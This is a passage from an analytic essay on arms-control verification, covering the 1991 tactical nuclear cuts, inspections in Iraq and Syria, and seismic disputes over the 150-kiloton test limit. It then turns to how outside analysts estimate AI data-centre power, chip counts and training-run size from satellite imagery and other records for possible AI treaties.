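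The INF talks began in 1981 and produced inspection only six years later, but for most of that time Soviet leaders did not want it. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and within three years his government had signed two agreements that allowed inspectors. This fits Vaynman's suggestion that a change of leader can make arms control possible. It also suggests that inspection can be arranged quickly once both sides want it, although the delegates in Stockholm had spent more than two years preparing before Akhromeyev arrived.

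Once the Soviet Union was willing to accept inspections, the United States became more cautious about them. It had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, but it dropped that demand in August 1987, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive plants at home. For decades, the American government had not had to decide how much inspection it would accept itself, because the Soviets had refused.

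### The tactical nuclear cuts of 1991

By the autumn of 1991, Soviet refusal to admit inspectors could no longer explain why an agreement lacked them. Inspections under the INF Treaty had been running for three years, and in July the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty on long-range weapons with a large inspection system. The cuts that President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced that autumn are therefore a better test than anything from the 1960s of whether haste explains the absence of inspectors.

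In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the coup, American officials could not be sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea. Bush asked for proposals in early September. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October.

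The two leaders did not negotiate a text or arrange any verification. Bush chose this approach to save time. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, he thought that coordinated cuts would require lengthy and unnecessary negotiations, and he called for "swifter, bolder action". Of the cases in the table, this one has the most direct evidence that leaders left out inspections for the sake of speed.

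But Bush and Gorbachev acted quickly and still made very broad promises that neither could check. A nuclear artillery shell is small enough to store in an ordinary bunker, and American aircraft had failed to notice weapons of this kind in Cuba. The test ban was narrower, and each side could mostly check that the other was complying.

As a result, nobody outside Russia knows how large the Soviet and Russian cut was. Corin cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that Moscow had between 15,000 and 21,700 tactical weapons in 1991 and 3,590 in 2001, which would put the cut between about 11,400 and 18,100. By the same estimates, the United States went from 7,165 to 1,670, a cut of about 5,500. Corin's total of perhaps 17,000 weapons withdrawn by both sides fits the lower estimate of Moscow's cut. Even the American numbers are puzzling, because the United States promised to eliminate its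 850 warheads for the Lance missile but had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

The uncertainty also led to suspicion. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* quotes an American complaint from 2005 that Russia had not said publicly whether it had destroyed several types of weapons it had promised to eliminate.

Bush could accept this partly because he was giving up weapons his armed forces had little use for. A study for General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and trouble-prone. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled its weapons anyway because they were obsolete. If he was right, Russia had little to gain by cheating, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning the United States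 needed little monitoring to deter it. Critics conclude that the announcements changed very little.

The tactical cuts, the Cuban settlement and the resolution on orbital weapons all lacked inspectors, and none was legally binding. In each case the leaders relied on letters, speeches or a UN resolution, and so avoided a treaty that the US Senate would have had to approve. Haste may weaken an agreement's legal form more than it narrows what the agreement covers. *Bombs in orbit?* argues that because the 1963 promise on orbital weapons was not binding, the United States had no obligation to verify that Moscow was keeping it. Verification became a pressing question only when the promise became a treaty.

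### Iraq, Syria and inspection under pressure

The inspections in Iraq began sooner after a crisis than any the superpowers accepted for themselves. Fighting in the Gulf War stopped on 28 February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and others they chose themselves. Iraq accepted the resolution three days later, and the first team arrived in May.

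Iraq resisted inspection even though it had just lost a war and the Council was keeping economic sanctions in force until it complied. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Years of intrusive inspection did not settle whether Iraq still had forbidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 on the grounds that it did, and found no stockpiles.

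The agreement on Syria's chemical weapons came even faster. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government's forces in response. The American and Russian foreign ministers met in Geneva on 12 September and by 14 September had agreed on a plan to remove all of Syria's chemical weapons and give inspectors the right to visit any site. The inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country the following June.

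The inspectors could account for the chemicals Syria had declared much more easily than for any it had kept back. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

In both countries, outsiders wrote the terms. The American and Russian ministers in Geneva did not have to open their own bases, so they risked few of their own secrets. Khrushchev was in much the same position when he accepted inspectors for Cuba. Governments find it much easier to agree quickly on inspections when a third country has to let the inspectors in.

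Castro's refusal shows that weakness alone does not make a state accept inspectors. Cuba was far weaker than either superpower, but it kept inspectors out because Kennedy would not invade to force inspections and Khrushchev could not persuade Castro. Iraq and Syria accepted inspectors under pressure from governments that had just used force or were openly threatening to.

Countries can also accept inspectors quickly without being compelled to. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, signed an inspection agreement that September, and received international inspectors in November. Nobody was threatening to attack it, although it was under economic sanctions for other reasons. By then it had no arsenal for the inspectors to expose, and its government wanted to show that the country had changed.

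The United States and the Soviet Union could take neither route in 1963, because they could not compel each other and both were keeping large arsenals whose details they wanted to hide. None of these cases involved two such rivals agreeing to inspections on their own territory within weeks of first discussing them.

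## Underground testing after 1963 and the 150-kiloton limit

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted all their nuclear tests underground and tested more often. Together they averaged about 30 tests a year from 1945 to the summer of 1963, and about 40 a year from then until the last American test, in 1992.

| Country | Tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space (all before the treaty) | Underground tests before the treaty | Underground tests after the treaty |
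|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | about 115 | about 700 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. For much of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, largely because American officials estimated explosion sizes with a formula they had not corrected enough for Soviet rock.

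### Fallout and leaks

The treaty succeeded as a health measure. By United Nations estimates, the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, a twentieth of the natural background, and fell below a tenth of its peak by the end of the century. The earlier tests had probably done harm. Burr and Montford cite a US government study that tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.

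Underground tests were also much smaller than atmospheric ones. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the combined yield of all Soviet underground tests up to the mid-1980s at about 19 megatons. A single bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in the atmosphere in 1961 yielded 57 megatons, according to the National Academies.

France and China never signed the treaty and went on testing in the open air. France exploded more than 40 devices over Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, and China more than 20 over its western desert between 1964 and 1980. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, so public and diplomatic pressure could sometimes drive testing underground without the treaty. Such pressure probably would not have stopped the superpowers, since they had carried out their heaviest series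 of tests in 1961 and 1962, when public alarm was already high.

Some underground tests leaked, or "vented". The treaty banned tests that sent debris across a border but did not say how much debris counted. On a strict reading, any detectable trace abroad was a breach, so the limit became tighter as air samplers improved. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan sent debris as far as Japan. When Washington asked for an explanation, Moscow replied that the amount was too small to matter. In December 1970, an American test in Nevada called Baneberry accidentally released a large cloud of radioactive dust, though its yield was only 10 kilotons. The Reagan administration declared in 1985 that Soviet venting had broken the treaty.

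In February 1989, radioactive gas leaked twice from Soviet tests and drifted over a town about 45 miles from the Kazakh test site, setting off a popular movement to close the site. The leaks had more effect than the diplomatic complaints, and the last test there took place that October.

### What the treaty did to weapons development

The treaty did little to slow the design of new warheads. The Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting it included commitments to keep the weapons laboratories strong and to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground testing routine. It also removed much of the public pressure for a total ban, and governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years.

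Evernden and Marsh reconstructed the two test programmes from the published depths of American explosions and the seismic records of Soviet ones. They concluded that the United States developed more sophisticated thermonuclear warheads in the decade after 1965, and that Soviet designers did similar work five to ten years later.

The treaty did rule out some experiments. In 1962 an American nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up damaged distant satellites. After 1963 neither side could repeat such a test to learn how the effects would disrupt its radars, communications or missile defences. The treaty also prevented most full-scale tests of how well missile silos withstood a nearby blast. Supporters of a total ban valued these restrictions because uncertainty about such effects made missile defence harder to justify.

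### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974

Washington and Moscow took up the idea of limiting underground tests in the spring of 1974, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July. They hurried because of a summit meeting, not a crisis. The next treaty on long-range missiles would not be ready for the summit, and Nixon, a month from resigning over Watergate, wanted to show that he could still conduct foreign policy.

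Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, describe how the Americans chose 150 kilotons. The head of the disarmament agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned overnight that the Defense Secretary would accept nothing below 150, and raised the offer. Officials thought seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three limits. They most likely chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons.

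The limit would not take effect until 31 March 1976, so both sides could test large warheads before then. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later said that American tests just before the deadline had provided the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads. The limit also allowed the most important tests. A thermonuclear weapon has two stages, and Evernden and Marsh estimate that the first, which sets off the second, yields no more than 10 to 30 kilotons. Designers could test that stage in full, or with a weakened second stage, and calculate how the full weapon would perform.

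To help each side interpret its seismic records, the treaty required an exchange of data:

- the boundaries and geology of the test areas
- the location of each test after it took place
- the yields and other details of two past or new explosions in each geologically distinct area

The last item would have let each side calibrate its instruments by checking their readings against explosions of known size. But the exchange was due only when both countries ratified the treaty. President Ford did not want a Senate debate in an election year, President Carter preferred to pursue a total ban, and President Reagan wanted stronger verification first. Both governments said they were observing the limit anyway, but for twelve years they lacked the data that would have made it easier to check.

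The 1974 treaty partly supports the claim that haste keeps inspectors out. It had no observers, and its negotiators had no time before the summit to deal with explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. They left those for a companion treaty, which took 18 months of intense work and let foreign observers with instruments attend any group of simultaneous explosions totalling more than 150 kilotons. However, the negotiators did not use the extra 18 months to add observers to weapon tests. A canal project also had fewer secrets to protect than a weapons site, and in 1974 neither government thought it needed inspectors to enforce a limit as high as 150 kilotons.

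### How seismologists estimate yield

At 150 kilotons nobody had trouble detecting a test or telling it from an earthquake. The difficulty was measuring it. Seismologists first work out a magnitude. Each station measures the height of the fastest waves, the P-waves, divides it by the time one wave takes to pass, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, and a formula converts it into a yield *Y* in kilotons:

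magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

Seismologists find the constants *a* and *b* by plotting the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they know. American officials knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, but hardly any Soviet yields.

The constants depend on the rock, including the rock far below the bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that Nevada lies above unusually hot and perhaps partly molten rock, which absorbs much of the P-waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P-waves well, so an explosion there produces a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

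Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give constants for both sites, for well-buried explosions in hard rock:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*)
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(*Y*)

If the Soviet Union set off exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 (the base-10 logarithm of 150), or 6.08. An American analyst using the Nevada constants would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, and 10 to the power 2.67 is about 467 kilotons, about three times the limit. With those constants, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

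Analysts can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from each Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. Changing the correction by a tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated yield by about a third.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield of the same 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
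| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

The right correction depends on the starting constants, and in the 1980s seismologists were still arguing about values between 0.35 and 0.45. They are still refining such formulas. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derives a new one from yields announced after the Cold War.

### The accusations and the seismologists' reply

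American officials had early warning of the problem from one of their own tests. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb beneath an Alaskan island, where the rock is also colder than in Nevada, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

The US Air Force nevertheless began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976, and the Carter administration later protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2. The panel kept it small because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This was a defensible aim for an intelligence service guarding against surprise, but it made false accusations much more likely.

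In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the 150-kiloton limit, and his administration repeated the charge for years. Some who believed it estimated the largest Soviet tests at between 260 and 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* criticized the correction to the yield estimates, saying the Carter administration had used it to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that had first looked like 300 kilotons.

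The accusers had one argument that did not depend on the correction. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. The later tests must have exceeded the limit if the earlier ones had been at it, but nobody knew whether they had. The Office of Technology Assessment reports another suggested explanation for the rise, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site.

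Seismologists responded by measuring surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. These waves lose little strength there, so one formula for them works in hard rock almost anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that yields calculated from P-waves with the Nevada constants were three to four times as large as those calculated from surface waves. P-wave travel times gave a separate estimate of the correction for Semipalatinsk, 0.45, which agreed with the surface-wave results.

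Even with that correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest tests there. They did not think the Soviet Union had cheated, because they expected small errors in the formula to account for the excess and because a 175-kiloton test would have taught Soviet designers nothing that a 150-kiloton test would not. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986, using somewhat different methods. The evidence fitted Soviet compliance well, but it could not rule out a few tests slightly over the limit.

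Part of the dispute was over how to interpret the uncertainty in seismic estimates. Officials described the estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40. A government could not rely on measurement error to hide a violation, because the error was just as likely to make its test look bigger.

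Random error also shrinks when analysts average the estimates from many tests. If the Soviet Union had carried out ten tests of 200 kilotons, the average of the ten estimates would have had an uncertainty factor of about 1.25 (two raised to the power 1/√10). That average would almost certainly have fallen between 160 and 250 kilotons, above the limit. Averaging does not remove the error caused by a wrong constant, however. If the correction is too small, every estimate is too high, and tests within the limit can look like violations no matter how many are averaged.

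When analysts used a correction below 0.35, their estimates for about ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 exceeded 150 kilotons. The same methods put about the same number of American tests above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this normal, since half of all tests at exactly the limit will measure slightly over it. William Burns, the director of the disarmament agency, told Congress in June 1988 that violations were likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, reasoning the Soviet Union could also have used to accuse the United States.

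### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan's officials wanted to replace distant seismic stations with an instrument called CORRTEX at the test site. A team drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and recorders on the surface measure how fast the crushed end moves. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. The administration claimed this would measure yields to within a factor of 1.3, or 30 per cent.

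The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations could measure yields as well as CORRTEX once someone had calibrated the Soviet test site. CORRTEX needed foreign technicians at every test it measured, and it could not detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change its yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

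They suspect that officials who opposed a total ban promoted CORRTEX to waste time. Paine's work for an environmental group that campaigned against testing may be a reason to doubt this, but Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the method's limitations as virtues because they would waste time.

The two governments agreed to try both methods on each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists watched a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to press reports, the CORRTEX cables at the Nevada test measured about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, thousands of kilometres away, had measured 140. The State Department said that the test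 had been within the limit. It probably was, because both CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by much less than the method's 30 per cent margin of error. American officials were asking others to attribute the high readings to measurement error, an explanation they had not accepted for Soviet tests.

The experiment also led to the delayed exchange of data. In June 1988 the two sides gave each other details of past tests, including the yields of five Soviet tests. The next year a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. Seismic readings from Norway, available for four of the recent tests, agreed with the announced yields to within 30 per cent. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit.

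New protocols gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, so American inspectors never used their new right on a Soviet test, and the agreed verification was of little use. It had come sixteen years after the limit itself, which took only a few months to negotiate.

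### Calibration and an agreed margin

Because designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new bomb will be, the 1974 negotiators agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They did not agree on how large the error in a measurement from abroad could be, or on which formula to use to estimate a test's power from it. The United States kept the constants in its formula secret, so Soviet officials could not work out in advance how powerful a legal test would appear to the Americans.

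Calibrating a test site allows a much smaller margin above the limit. Suppose the parties agree to complain only about readings that a 150-kiloton test would produce once in 40 times. With an uncertainty factor of two, they would ignore readings up to 300 kilotons, and an illegal 250-kiloton test would go unchallenged about 70 per cent of the time. With the factor of 1.3 that seismologists expected at a calibrated site, complaints could begin at 195 kilotons, and the same test would go unchallenged about 3 per cent of the time. If outsiders used a data centre's electricity use to check a cap on training runs, they would need a similar conversion, from power to FLOP, and a similar margin.

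Negotiators could also limit seismic magnitude, which instruments record directly, instead of yield. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, partly to avoid arguments about how rock affects the readings. Compliance would not have depended on the constants used to convert magnitude to kilotons, but the limit would have treated the two sides unequally. By the formulas of Khalturin and colleagues, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 11 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk.

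## What outsiders can see of data centres and training runs

Seismologists could estimate the size of an underground explosion because its waves crossed borders. A training run sends out no comparable signal, but almost all the electricity a data centre's chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can use that equipment to estimate how much computing the building could do, but they can't tell what it is computing.

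Most of the published work comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it builds from commercial satellite images and public documents. Intelligence agencies have more sources than these, so a large state could probably find out at least as much.

### From cooling fans to chips

The search for a data centre usually starts with written sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organisations' databases among its leads. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the group's analysts scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio also turned up new Amazon and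 Microsoft ones.

An AI data centre has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around it, which distinguish it from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that most of these features are recognisable at a resolution of 50 centimetres, although the small fans on some chillers need 30 centimetres or better. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

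Companies seldom publish a site's power, so analysts count its cooling units and measure their fans. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a good clue to power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that uses a unit's type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the formula gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building states the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard method.

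Some of that heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so the next step is to isolate IT power, the electricity that goes to the servers and the network between them:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Analysts estimate a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by a factor between 1.2 and 1.4, depending on the operator. If a permit or a utility has revealed the total, they divide by that factor to estimate the IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of about 1.3, so a site that draws 130 megawatts has about 100 for its computers.

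The last step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power use by an overhead factor to cover the rest of the server and the network, and uses 1.74 where it has no better figure. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with this overhead, so 100 megawatts would run about 82,000 of them. If nobody has disclosed which chips a data centre uses, the analysts infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

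These estimates are rough. Cooling equipment can remove twice as much heat as the formula predicts, or half as much, depending on how the operator runs it. The formula's results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values that Epoch AI could find. That range makes the formula look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the formula to fit the same values. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

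Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the group had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity, which a government hiding a data centre would not supply.

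The Federation's report compares images with what companies and utilities have said. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Counting gas turbines gave a clearer result. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structure of its data centre was complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August.

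In both cases, as in treaty monitoring, analysts compared a declaration with a picture, but they already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal too little about the number and type of chips to be used for tracking the spread of computing power.

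### Huawei's site at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) apply the method in a country that discloses less and to chips that Nvidia did not make. The Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers and so probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

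The analysts looked for signs of activity to tell which buildings were running. One image shows vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs.

In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of those three buildings at 170 megawatts. An estimate based only on their cooling would be higher, but Epoch reduces its figures to match the share of racks reportedly in use in the area, about 76 per cent. From Huawei's sales, it infers that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100.

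The Horinger data centre has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, and only part of the uncertainty comes from counting fans. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes another Chinese site with almost the same IT power, 169 megawatts, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is lower because Epoch AI thinks the site is full of H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. An analyst who knew the exact power of such a site but guessed the wrong chip could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two and a half. As with the seismologists' constants, a mistake in converting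 power to computing capacity distorts every estimate that uses the conversion.

Some of the evidence came from sources other than satellites. Huawei documents indicated that the campus had servers for training and running large models, and a local government notice helped establish when the fourth building was completed.

### How much analysts have found

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The figure was about 15 per cent in November 2025, so a small group using commercial images roughly tripled its coverage in 13 months. The remaining capacity may be missing from the database without being secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot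 of chips.

Outsiders can also look for hidden capacity by tracing who owns the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even when the owner of a chip is known, the building that houses it may not be.

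They write that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The Federation is much less confident. Its report deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it doubts that analysts could find even those without some idea of the location. The two views may differ less than they seem to, because an analyst who looks closely at a 10-megawatt data centre may well recognise it, but somebody first has to find it among all the other industrial buildings in a large country.

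*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The West similarly wanted to combine seismic stations with inspectors in the test ban talks.

### Run size, chips and power

A rule about training runs concerns the total number of operations, so analysts need to know how large a site a given run requires. The arithmetic is simple:

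FLOP = chips × 10¹⁵ per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. At 35 per cent, one H100 working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The table divides the total operations in four sizes of run by that number to give the number of chips needed. Its power figures are based on 1.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, multiplied by 1.3 to cover the whole facility.

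| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 330 | 0.4 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 4 MW | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 | 40 MW | 52 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 330,000 | 400 MW | 520 MW |

On these figures, a site built for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be among the larger data centres in the world and very hard to miss. A site for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need well over Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts, while one for 10²⁵ would need less.

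The table's inputs are debatable. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts by themselves and about 150 with their servers and network. The larger estimate works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would raise every power figure in the table by a quarter.

The speed of the chip matters more. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and almost twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. If utilisation stays the same, 8-bit training roughly halves the number of chips and the power a run needs.

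Newer chips also do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts. Each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the rack does the work of 180 H100s with a little over half the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while record computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends continue, computing per megawatt at the largest sites will double about every two years, and the power figures in the table will halve just as often.

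A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Spread over a year, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 9,000 H100s and 11 megawatts. Also using 8-bit numbers and Blackwell chips would cut the power to about 3 megawatts, and the run could then fit in a building that satellites might well miss. But competitors may have better models before the run ends. That risk would probably deter a company in a commercial race more than a government that wanted one particular capability.

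Inferior chips make a training run more visible because they use more power for the same computation. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same hardware would draw about 70 megawatts. On Zhangbei's H20s, it would draw about 175 megawatts. As a side effect, American export controls have made large Chinese training runs easier to detect from space.

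The same arithmetic can show that a known site is too small for a run. Under the table's assumptions and Epoch AI's central estimate, Horinger could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks but would need more than a year for 10²⁷, or about 200 days if it used 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2, with 14 times the capacity, could complete 10²⁷ in a month. An outside observer can be fairly confident that Horinger did not train a 10²⁷ FLOP model within three months.

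### Insiders, electricity, customs and banks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that governments could use without the other state's consent. One is remote sensing, which a state could try to defeat by building underground or pumping waste heat into a large body of water. The table gives the other four.

| Source | What it could reveal | How a state could defeat it |
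|---|---|---|
| Insiders who report violations | A secret site or a secret run | Strict secrecy and small teams |
| Electricity use | Large clusters of chips, and possibly how operators use them | Disguised consumption, or a site inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chip imports than known sites need | Domestic chips, or older ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |

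Wasil and colleagues call all five methods national technical means, which is much broader than the term's usual meaning. The 1972 promise not to interfere with such means suits satellites. But Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government might get electricity data through espionage, and no state is likely to promise not to interfere with foreign spies in its grid operator.

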